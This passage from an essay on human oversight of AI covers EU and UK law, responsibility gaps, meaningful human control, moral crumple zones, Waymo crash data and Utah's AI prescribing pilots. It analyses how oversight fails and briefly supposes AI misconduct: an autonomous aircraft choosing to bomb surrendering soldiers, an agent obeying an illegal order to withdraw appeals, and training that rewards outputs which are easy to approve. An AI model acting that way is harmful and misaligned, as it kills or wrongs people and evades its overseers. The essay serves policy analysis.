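These reasons shaped the EU's approach before it had an AI law. In April 2019 the European Commission's independent expert group published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The guidelines rest on values such as human dignity and set out four principles, which *Towards a responsible innovation* lists as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group based oversight on the first principle rather than on prevention of harm. PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* reproduces the passage, which says that AI should support people's decision-making "as prescribed by the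 principle of respect for human autonomy". *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a summary by SCL, shows robustness and safety as a separate requirement, so a perfectly safe system could still fail under the guidelines if it limited or misguided people's autonomy. Article 14 of the AI Act focuses on risks and so has a narrower purpose, although a broad reading of the fundamental rights it protects brings back some of the 2019 reasoning.

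The British version of the argument puts more weight on the person affected. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, concentrated on equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. People can hardly challenge the use of AI if they do not know it has affected them. According to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (2026), the committee therefore wants anyone who deploys an AI system with significant effects to disclose its use and give "a full and comprehensible explanation" of it. The committee also holds, in its summary *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough.

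A faultless machine would wrong nobody, so nobody would need a remedy against it. But the claimant cannot tell from outside whether the machine is faultless, and so still has reason to want disclosure and an explanation.

In the post *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026), a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, spells out what the committee expects of a reviewer. The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. These conditions are sensible, but they are proposals. Privacy International reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the government's deadline for answering the committee passed without any commitments.

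A right to contest a machine's decisions can be useful even if the machine is faultless, because many legal decisions require judgement. If the rules excuse a missed appointment for "good reason", somebody has to decide whether caring for a sick neighbour counts, and people may reasonably disagree. Software can be faultless only by some standard, and a hearing is one of the places where people argue about what that standard should be. The objection that every challenge to a faultless machine would fail is nearly right for sums, since a claimant whose income the software has added up correctly gains little from having an official add it up again.

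Oversight that protects dignity and contestability also differs from oversight that protects safety. A claimant who wants a hearing needs an official who will listen, give reasons and change the decision if persuaded. An engineer who monitors error rates may prevent many more wrong decisions but does not meet that need. Crick makes a similar point, drawing on *Humans in the Loop* (2023), which distinguishes the jobs that people do in automated systems, including correcting errors, justifying decisions and providing accountability. One person appointed to do all of these jobs may do none of them well.

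### The responsibility gap

When software wrongly refuses a claim, someone should answer for it. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that when machines learn, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for what they do.

People are normally responsible for what they control. A manufacturer explains in a manual what a machine will do, and an operator who uses the machine accordingly takes over control of it and responsibility for the results. The same applies when people already know how a product behaves without a manual. Someone who burns down a house while using an ordinary candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

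A machine that changes its own rules after the sale does not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its program since leaving the factory. In Matthias's view, nobody had enough control over the lift to be responsible for what it did, and this is the responsibility gap. Matthias argues that society must either accept the gap or stop using such machines, and dismisses the second course as "not a realistic option".

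The article concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer may still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning. This point deserves more than a footnote, because although the manufacturer could not predict that particular wait, it chose to sell a lift whose behaviour it could not predict. Many of today's AI models also stop changing once they are released, so a developer can test the same model it sells, though not in every situation where customers will use it.

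The article also describes a difficult case for anyone who wants people to remain able to intervene. In rural areas with no senior pathologist, a program diagnoses lung cancer from images of cells. Its makers accept more false alarms to avoid missing a cancer. An expert could check each diagnosis, but Matthias points out that nobody would need the program if such an expert were available. A strict requirement of individual review could therefore leave people with no diagnosis. A distant hospital could check a sample every month and withdraw the program if it performed badly. That would keep a duty-holder informed, but too late for patients already misdiagnosed.

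Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war and drew a more restrictive conclusion. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft acts for its own reasons, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, and not because of a malfunction. Sparrow considers blaming the people who designed it, the officer who sent it or the machine itself, and finds none of these options satisfactory. The more autonomous the machine is, the less fair it seems to blame the designers or the officer, and it is hard to see how anyone could hold the machine responsible. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it.

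Being able to hold someone responsible for a death is "a minimal expression of respect" for the enemy, and the dead soldiers' relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. These reasons go beyond safety, since they would apply even to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than human soldiers do. The argument is much weaker for the welfare office, because it depends on the machine acting on its own ends in a strong sense. If the fraud software merely applies patterns from old cases, the provider and the office cannot use its autonomy as an excuse.

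Sparrow accepts that requiring a person to approve every use of lethal force would avoid the problem for a time. But armies want autonomous weapons partly because battles are getting faster, and a person who must approve each shot slows the weapon down. Any office that buys software to clear a backlog faces a milder form of the same pressure.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a way to keep people responsible for highly autonomous machines. They start from a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an act if it came from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. They treat the machine as part of how people decide and act, and from this derive two conditions for "meaningful human control".

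The first is tracking, which requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. A system that gets the right answer for the wrong reason does not meet this requirement. In one well-known experiment, a program seemed to have learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies very well. It was actually detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

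The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. That person need not be in control when things go wrong. For example, a drunk driver may be incapable of responsible choice at the time of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink before driving.

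The welfare software that refuses claims can be tested against both conditions. Suppose it learned from past fraud cases, mostly from two districts where investigators had concentrated. The proper reason for refusing a claim is that the claimant is not entitled to the money. To test for tracking, the provider takes 1,000 honest claims, changes only the addresses to ones in those two districts, and runs them again. If refusals go up, the software is responding to where investigators once looked, much as the other program responded to snow, and it fails on tracking even if 95 percent of its decisions are right.

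For tracing, suppose the provider's engineers know that the software does badly with claimants whose earnings vary from month to month, but assume that caseworkers handle those claims. The head of claims accepts responsibility for every refusal, but has read only that the software is "95 percent accurate" and uses it for every claimant. The condition fails because no single person both understands the system and feels answerable for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

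The office could fix both failures. The provider would retrain the software on claims sampled evenly across districts. It would also tell the head of claims about irregular earnings, and the head of claims would send those cases to a caseworker. Having a clerk click "approve" on every refusal would not fix either failure.

These conditions do not guarantee good decisions. If a minister wants to cut spending and orders software that refuses every doubtful claim, the software tracks the minister's reasons and everyone knows whom to hold responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. Much depends on which reasons count as relevant, and that is a moral and political question. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* adds that a system may perfectly track the reasons closest to its actions but fail to track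 more distant ones. For example, software could do exactly what a manager under pressure to close files wants, yet defeat the purpose for which parliament created the benefit.

The tracing condition is also hard to meet when developers do not fully know what their systems can do. It requires understanding a system's capabilities and effects, but not every number in the model. A well-tested tool with a single use could therefore pass, while an agent with access to all of the office's databases might fail because perhaps nobody can foresee its effects. *Meaningful human control* (2021) pointed out that the conditions were still too general for designers to build from directly.

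One inexpensive check is to ask the people involved who is responsible for what. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research that applied the two conditions in interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features, and proposes similar interviews for agents that prepare changes to working software. If the answers conflict, the organisation has no shared understanding of its responsibilities. The welfare office could ask its provider and its head of claims who handles irregular earnings, and would probably discover the problem in an afternoon.

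### Companies already act through others

A company fills in tax returns or treats patients through its employees and contractors, and the law still holds the company to its duties. If a hospital can meet its duty of care through a surgeon without a manager watching every movement, it seems arbitrary to forbid a welfare office from meeting its duty through software.

This objection is right that the holder of a duty need not do the work personally, and nothing in the six steps requires it to. But the hospital relies on more than its own supervision. The surgeon also has legal duties, can lose a licence or face a lawsuit, and can refuse an instruction that would harm the patient, or stop and ask if something looks odd. When the office delegates to software, there is no second duty-holder, so the office can rely only on evidence about the software and its own ability to correct it.

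Another concern, raised by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, is that AI may cause harm very quickly and on a huge scale. A prejudiced caseworker may mistreat dozens of claimants before a colleague notices, but software can repeat one mistake in every office in the country at the same time.

Defenders of delegation can reply that organisations also rely on machines that have no licence to lose, such as aircraft autopilots. These machines are tested at length first, and a pilot is usually on board. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the system that steers an aircraft to avoid a collision with another. In an emergency lasting a fraction of a second, pilots normally defer to it, though they can override it. A pilot should check beforehand that the system will allow them to do their duty, but that check relies on engineers and inspectors, who may be responsible if they were careless.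 Delegating to machines can therefore be reasonable if somebody has checked them.

The rule that duties must stay with people is incomplete until the law specifies which people and gives them the means to fulfil those duties. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that large developers are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot risks. It wants those best able to prevent harm to be responsible for doing so. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* applies a similar rule inside a company, where responsibility should move to whoever already holds the controls. Otherwise, an overseer may be blamed for harm they had no power to prevent.

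### Making owners pay instead

A more radical objection is that people must answer for AI systems but nobody needs to watch them. The law could make the owner pay for all the harm a system causes, whether or not the owner was careless. Such strict liability would close part of the responsibility gap, because the executive on the 34th floor would receive compensation without having to prove that anyone could have predicted the lift's behaviour.

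Making owners pay for harm would also give them a reason to be careful. They would choose oversight if it costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent, or better testing or a simpler system if that would prevent the same harm more cheaply. Legislators would not have to guess which method works, which is an advantage where a mandatory overseer does little good.

However, the incentive depends on whether the owner can pay. Suppose oversight costs €500,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a €1 billion accident by 1 in 1,000. The oversight is worth €1 million a year to society. But an owner with €10 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so the oversight is worth only €10,000 a year to the owner. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that had to cover the whole loss could require oversight before selling the policy, though this would not help victims who never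 learn of the harm.

Compensation also cannot repair some harms. It does not bring back the soldiers who were trying to surrender or tell their relatives why they died, and it does not return the days a person loses when the police wrongly detain them after a false facial match. The law has to prevent such harms. A draft study for the Council of Europe treats prevention as part of a state's human rights obligations, which include having effective mechanisms to "prevent and forestall" violations and holding those who profit from the technology responsible for its consequences.

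The same is true of rights whose value is not financial. If paying were enough, the welfare office could refuse to hear any appeals and send each complainant a cheque. It would then be paying to ignore a right that claimants hold against it. Strict liability works better for losses such as the executive's missed meeting, where the victim knows what happened and money makes good most of the damage. Legally requiring somebody to watch the lift would add little in that case. But a claimant who wrongly loses sickness benefit may lose their home before the office pays the arrears with interest two years later.

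## The view that oversight rules give false assurance

Keeping legal duties with people protects a claimant only if the people supervising the software can do what the law expects of them. Critics of oversight rules think supervisors usually cannot. They also argue that the rules can do harm, because an agency that can point to a human reviewer will find it easier to adopt software it should have rejected.

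Both sides can cite MIDAS, the system Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud. It flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often did not check, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who had not replied, in many cases with no human involved. *Humans in the Loop*, by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price, reports that an audit later found 93 percent of these fully automated fraud findings to be wrong, compared with 44 percent of those that staff had also reviewed. The reviewers may have removed about half of the errors, or they may have had easier cases, but a 44 percent error rate is still terrible. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud, which does not by itself lower that rate.

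### Green's review of 41 policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, sorted 41 policies by what they require. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does, on the assumption that human involvement improves decisions. Another 14 stress officials' discretion to depart from the software's advice, which helps only if officials can tell good advice from bad. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input, on the assumption that officials can provide it under the right conditions.

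Green finds little support for any of these assumptions. An agency can escape a rule against solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve", although the SCHUFA and Uber rulings have since made this harder in Europe. Experiments suggest that people with discretion often follow bad advice and override good advice, and that explanations do not reliably help. Overseers also have many cases and little time, a problem Green raised in the Financial Times, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

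The more serious charge is that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges at sentencing consult COMPAS, a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The defendant had objected that the program's method was a trade secret. The court relied partly on the judges' freedom to reject the score, which left the objection largely unresolved. It also required a written warning about the program's limits, but an experiment cited in *Humans in the Loop* found that such warnings had limited effects.

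Reviewers can also take the blame for the software's mistakes when something goes wrong. After a false facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The detectives may well have been sloppy, but blaming them drew attention away from the software's error.

It is harder to establish how far oversight rules help bad software spread than to establish that reviewers are weak. Michigan let MIDAS decide many cases with no reviewer, so some agencies evidently don't need human oversight to justify using such software. *Loomis* is better evidence that oversight helps software gain approval, because the court gave the judges' discretion as a reason for allowing the program.

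### Making the agency prove its case

Green proposes "institutional oversight," which would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that kind of decision and provide empirical evidence for any human oversight it proposes. It would then have to submit this justification to democratic public review and get approval.

Suppose the welfare office wants its software to refuse claims, with a caseworker checking each refusal. It could take 500 refusals from a trial run, including 100 it knows to be wrong, and have caseworkers review them under ordinary time pressure. If they found only 30 of the 100, the office could not cite their review as its safeguard. It would have to show that the software was acceptable with most of its errors uncorrected, or give up the plan.

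Under this burden, an office that cannot yet prove its case must keep the old procedure even if it is worse. Caseworkers without software also refuse valid claims, so a fair trial would measure the old procedure too. Green also designed the scheme for governments. An employer that buys hiring software is not accountable to voters, so a regulator would probably have to judge its evidence instead.

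### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest operator of a highly automated system can similarly protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for an accident. This can happen even though the operator had only limited control and the people who designed or managed the system may have had at least as much.

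At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no instrument that directly showed the water level in the core. The operators misread the indirect signs, concluded there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Newspapers, relying on official press releases, blamed human error. Yet a clogged pipe that contributed to the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and the managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it.

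Regulators can create a crumple zone in advance. Elish points out that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. Airbus had begun to replace sensors of that kind, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where the crew mainly monitors the automation. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Because the autopilot had met its certification standard, only the crew could be said to have failed.

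*Humans in the Loop* also describes how the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another vessel in 2017 after its crew lost track of which station was steering. Ten sailors died. The label showing who had control was in tiny type. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system.

The operators did make mistakes, as Elish accepts. Elish's argument is about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. Not every accident produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software fault caused a radiation machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known anything was wrong unless patients complained of pain, and investigators had found the cause by the time the public heard of the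 accidents. An overseer with a screen full of warnings, a stop button and too little time is far more exposed to blame, like the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe.

### When the operator is at fault

Courts can avoid the newspapers' mistake by asking what the operator was able to do. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) presents Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta's comparison of Spanish and French law, which sets out four conditions for judging this. The operator needs the relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real possibility of contradicting it, and effective power to intervene. A court must also ask whether the operator used that control. A caseworker who sees only a score, or whose manager reverses every override, would not meet all four conditions, so their signature on a refusal letter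 would be poor evidence of fault.

To hold someone liable for poor oversight, the claimant must show that it caused the loss. Often nobody can say whether a proper review would have caught the mistake. A court may then compensate the claimant for losing the chance of a better outcome, under the doctrine of loss of chance. If a proper review would have caught such a mistake 40 percent of the time, the claimant might receive 40 percent of the loss.

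The human overseer's lack of control does not automatically make the provider or deployer liable either. The court has to find out who controlled the conditions that mattered, such as the workload or the design of the screen. Silva Urdaneta thinks Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act may help a court decide how much care to expect, but would not treat a breach of them as enough to establish liability. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) urges lawmakers to avoid "scapegoating" humans, because human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control.

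### What the person is there to do

Having someone to blame is one of several reasons for keeping a person in the loop, though often no one admits to it. *Humans in the Loop* lists nine roles for that person, which the welfare office can illustrate.

| Role | Purpose | In the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix outputs that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the case | A caseworker clears a false fraud flag |
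| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | Staff process claims by hand during a fault |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | An official explains a refusal |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | The claimant gets a hearing with a human being |
| Accountability | Bear responsibility | The head of claims answers for wrong refusals |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | The office mentions its reviewers in a press release |
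| Friction | Slow the system down | No refusal goes out until someone has read it |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | A caseworker keeps a post |
| Interface | Help people use the system | A clerk enters the claimant's answers |

Different oversight roles require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies decisions must understand how the software reached them, but does not necessarily need the power to change them. A person who is there only to take the blame needs neither. If a rule does not name the role, designers cannot know which powers to provide, and nobody can check afterwards whether the person helped.

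Leaving the role unstated also lets people disguise their motives. Members of a profession who fear for their jobs can argue that they are needed to catch errors. They may be right, but if accuracy is the aim, requiring better software might achieve more.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price call the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A regulator sees that people handle context better than software and adds a person, assuming that the strengths of the two will combine. American rules on opioid prescriptions show why they may not. Many states require doctors to consult an algorithm when they prescribe controlled drugs. The company that makes it insists that its score does not replace the doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who overrules the score risks prosecution for overprescribing, and so has a strong reason to follow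 it even when it wrongly flags a cancer patient.

*Humans in the Loop* therefore recommends regulating the whole arrangement of software, people and organisation, as safety rules for railways and nuclear reactors do. A legislature that wanted reviewers to catch false facial-recognition matches, for example, could set a minimum accuracy for the software, require training and audits, and decide how much job security to give reviewers who report problems. These measures would do little for people who object to police surveillance itself, and for them the reviewer could amount to "ethics washing".

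### Humanwashing

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, make a similar accusation about the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use to greenwashing, in which companies make their products sound better for the environment than they are. In early work on remotely controlled machines, there was an actual loop in which sensors sent readings to a person, who sent instructions back. In everyday speech, keeping someone in the loop means only keeping them informed, usually without expecting them to act. A supplier whose "human in the loop" only receives information can leave customers thinking this person has control.

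The law has given suppliers a reason to do this. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that are solely automated, and the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues overstate the gap in data protection law, which SCHUFA and Uber narrowed, and they do not measure how often companies exploit it. Still, they give useful advice, which is that anyone who meets the phrase should ask what effect the person has on the decisions and what evidence there is of that effect.

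### Overseers who lose their skills

Even a reviewer with a clear role and proper powers may get worse at the job over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent keeps asking for permission, its user eventually stops reading the requests closely. The user also does less of the underlying work, and so loses the skill needed to judge it. Beginners may never acquire that skill. A caseworker who has not assessed a claim unaided for two years is poorly equipped to notice when an agent gets one wrong.

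Training could make this worse if developers treat users' approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Researchers have documented the loss of skills under automation for decades, but part of the case about AI agents rests on users' own reports and early studies, and Mitchell and colleagues present the training problem as a possibility. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as a plan unfolds. This difference is real, but it does not prove that people cannot learn the harder task.

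Mitchell and colleagues want to make individual overseers better at their work. Reviewers would write down their own view before seeing the agent's, take turns at reviewing, and regularly do the underlying task without AI. Employers would plant known errors in the agent's output, much like AESIA's "forced error" tests, and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training. Nobody would give an approval they benefit from. Mitchell and colleagues concede that tracking reviewers this closely is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

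If skills do fade, Green's demand for evidence would also need to include repeat trials by the office. A trial in the first month would not show how well caseworkers review refusals in the third year.

### Designing for overseers who fail

Johann Laux proposed "institutionalised distrust" in a 2024 article that Crick discusses. The idea comes from democratic government, which uses elections, courts and limited terms of office because officials may be incompetent or self-interested. Laux wants institutions to guard against the same failings in overseers. Crick argues that competence, information, incentives and organisational capacity decide whether oversight is substantive or ceremonial. To apply Laux's idea, the welfare office might move its reviewers to other work every few months and have a separate team, under a different manager, recheck a sample of their files.

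Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that oversight depends on relationships between people more than Article 14 recognises. Professionals develop much of their judgement by working together. If the software's output sounds certain, a caseworker has less reason to ask a colleague about a puzzling claim, and both learn less. Reviewers also need to work with developers, who can change the software, and with the people the decisions affect. A claimant who phones to correct an income figure may catch an error that every reviewer missed.

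This theory is harder to turn into law than Green's because no inspector can certify a good working relationship. But an inspector could check whether caseworkers have time to discuss difficult files, whether anybody answers the phone, and whether the provider responds to caseworkers' reports.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the AI Act can say it already requires much of this. Article 14 requires effective oversight and mentions automation bias. *Humans in the Loop* gave the 2021 draft some credit for its approach, but objected that organisations using a system had no oversight duty beyond following the provider's instructions. Article 26 of the final Act addresses much of that objection by placing duties on deployers. The law may also encourage better tools. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Andrews interviewed the researcher Cornelia Kutterer, who thought the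 Act might push developers to study how to make their models' decisions understandable.

This reply answers the complaint that the law requires only a human presence, because an office whose reviewers had no information and no power would be breaking the Act. It is a weaker answer to Green, who also criticizes policies that require meaningful involvement. If people cannot oversee AI effectively, a legal requirement to do so will not make them able to. Johannes Walter, an economist whom Andrews also interviewed, warned against treating oversight as a "panacea" and noted how little research there is on training judges to evaluate AI advice.

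Defenders still have a good answer to Green. On the stricter reading of Article 14, a provider that can find no workable form of oversight may not sell the system for a high-risk use. That comes close to the result Green wants, but the Act leaves much of the judgement to providers, who assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses. Article 27 requires public bodies to describe their oversight measures before they first use a high-risk system, but they need not prove that the measures work or obtain public approval. The unfinished European standards could fill part of this gap by requiring tests with real reviewers.

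The Act could also create new crumple zones. *Humans in the Loop* warned that the draft's heavy emphasis on strengthening the individual overseer might overload that person or set them up for blame. Andrews writes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the provider's instructions. A provider could write instructions that a caseworker with 60 files a day has no time to follow, then respond to a wrongful refusal by pointing to a step the caseworker skipped.

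## The view that some duties can be entrusted to the system

If human reviewers miss errors and then take the blame for them, it may be better to rely on the system. Where a machine already makes fewer mistakes than people, requiring a human step can add mistakes and delay. Developers may also be able to build legal and ethical limits into a system's behaviour. Supporters of this view want to entrust the system with carrying out a duty, such as giving way to a pedestrian, but they can still accept that a person or company remains liable. A taxi firm, for example, can answer in court for its driverless car.

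### Taxis without drivers

Some of the most extensive performance data come from Waymo, an American company that runs driverless taxis and publishes its own crash figures. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. At the average crash rate for those areas, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone over that distance. Waymo's cars had about three, which is 95 percent fewer. They also had 82 percent fewer crashes that caused any injury. The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault and injuries to people outside the taxi.

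The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in those areas, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo takes the human crash rate from police records, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the 32 percent that, by a federal estimate, are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent. The figure for serious crashes includes no such correction.

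Waymo's figures deserve some suspicion because they concern its own product, but US rules require it to report its crashes to the federal road safety regulator, and it publishes enough data for outsiders to repeat the calculations. The method comes from the company's peer-reviewed papers. The count of serious crashes may be too low, because Waymo lists a crash's severity as "unknown" until it has the police report. With only about three serious crashes on record, a few missing reports would change the estimate, though even three more serious crashes would leave the reduction at about 90 percent.

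The record has other limits. Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because its cars have not yet driven far enough for a reliable comparison. The data cover no freeways and no real snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. The figures pool many versions of the software, so they do not show how safe the latest version is. They also do not establish that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver, since nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. The comparison is still fair for deciding whether to allow the taxis, because they would replace the drivers now on the road.

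Waymo's figures are less direct evidence against human oversight, because they compare a machine with a human driver, whereas an oversight rule would put a person alongside the machine. As the earlier calculation about reviewers showed, that person helps only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Waymo's cars have an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles. A supervisor who rode along for 30,000 miles a year would see one roughly every 50 years and might well be unable to prevent it. In the meantime, they would have to avoid causing a crash by grabbing the wheel needlessly. A rule requiring such a supervisor in every taxi would be hard to defend on safety grounds.

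Waymo's cars still get some help from people. In an unusual situation, a car can contact a human agent for more information about its surroundings, which the company says is part of why it could expand safely. The crash record is therefore for cars with remote human help. The car decides when to request that help, which reverses the arrangement in Article 14 of the AI Act, where a person decides when to step in. Waymo's arrangement works only if the car can detect that it is in difficulty.

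Delay can also cause harm. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled the introduction of automated cars and found that releasing them when they were only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The result depends on the cars being safer than human drivers from the start, and somebody has to establish that before they are released.

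### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is trying to establish gradually that AI can be entrusted with a medical task. On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes treatment for mild to moderate acne. It is one of three AI pilots the state has added, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Patients pay a $4.99 subscription, describe their health and family history, and upload photographs of their face in different lighting. The system analyses the photographs and recommends a treatment, but it can recommend only treatments applied to the skin. Anything else goes to a clinician, and so do patients whose weekly check-ins show the treatment isn't working.

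In Utah's pilot of AI prescribing, the physician starts as a human in the loop and gradually becomes something closer to an auditor. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after the system has issued them up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said the middle stage covers about 500 further patients.

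In the early stages, 100 prescriptions without an error would show with 95 percent confidence only that the error rate was below about 3 percent, by the 3/*n* rule used earlier for the hiring software. After 500, the limit would fall to 0.6 percent, provided that the physicians noticed every mistake. Fadul says the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but test cases may differ from the pictures that paying customers take of themselves in poor light.

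The weekly samples are a weaker check. Suppose the system later writes 200 prescriptions a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and a software update makes 1 in every 100 wrong. Each week's sample would have about an 18 percent chance of containing a mistake. The physician would need about 15 weeks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one, and by then about 30 patients would have received the wrong treatment. That may be acceptable for acne creams, with patients who report back every week, but it would not be for insulin.

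The move from one stage to the next reportedly depends on the number of patients. It would be better to base it on how many mistakes the physicians find, and to return to full review after any major change to the software. The state receives monthly reports, but Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's Office of AI Policy, told KSL that the company itself submits the patient numbers and "any outcomes they've observed".

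An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, was more cautious in one respect. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, which summarises a commentary by the health law scholar Michelle Mello, reports that the first 250 patients are reviewed in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. A renewal repeats a decision that a licensed clinician has already made, whereas Nolla's system makes the first decision, and does so after a shorter period of review. However, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that Doctronic's list includes psychiatric drugs. A mistake with those could do far more damage than prescribing the wrong acne cream.

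Margaret Busse, who heads Utah's commerce department, told Fortune (2026) that the state hopes to learn where AI can work responsibly in "low-risk interactions in medicine" and bring down costs. Doctronic's founders already want to move on to new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, and Nolla is exploring birth control. Because the risks and the necessary questions are different, a good record on acne would be poor evidence for either, and each new use would need its own count.

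### Building agents to refuse illegal acts

Counting a system's mistakes works well when it repeats the same task thousands of times. An AI agent that searches databases one day and negotiates with a supplier the next may never build up a long record on any one task. For such systems, supporters of this view give more weight to their design.

The best-known proposal is "law-following AI", which O'Keefe and colleagues set out in 2025. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates the proposal: developers should design advanced agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people the agents work for. Suppose the head of claims at the welfare office has a target to meet and tells an agent to mark 300 open appeals as withdrawn. A law-following agent would refuse, while one built only to be helpful might do it in seconds.

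The proposal borrows from agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. An employee or broker must obey the law even when the boss instructs otherwise. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that agency law developed on the assumption that agents have this duty, which stops the people giving the orders from profiting while their agents harm others. An office that replaces its clerks with obedient software loses the people who might have refused an illegal order. Law-following AI is meant to restore the possibility of refusal. It therefore partly answers the objection that software, unlike a surgeon, has no legal duties of its own.

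Older machines needed no such proposal because they could not choose to break their rules. A ticket barrier, for example, cannot decide to let a friend through. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who called properly working machines "embodiments of law". That description fits the barrier, whose designers fixed its rule, better than a trained model, which may be able to recite a statute and still act against it. The article also cites a prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. That has not come true, and because people use the agents anyway, the question of how the agents treat the law is somewhat urgent.

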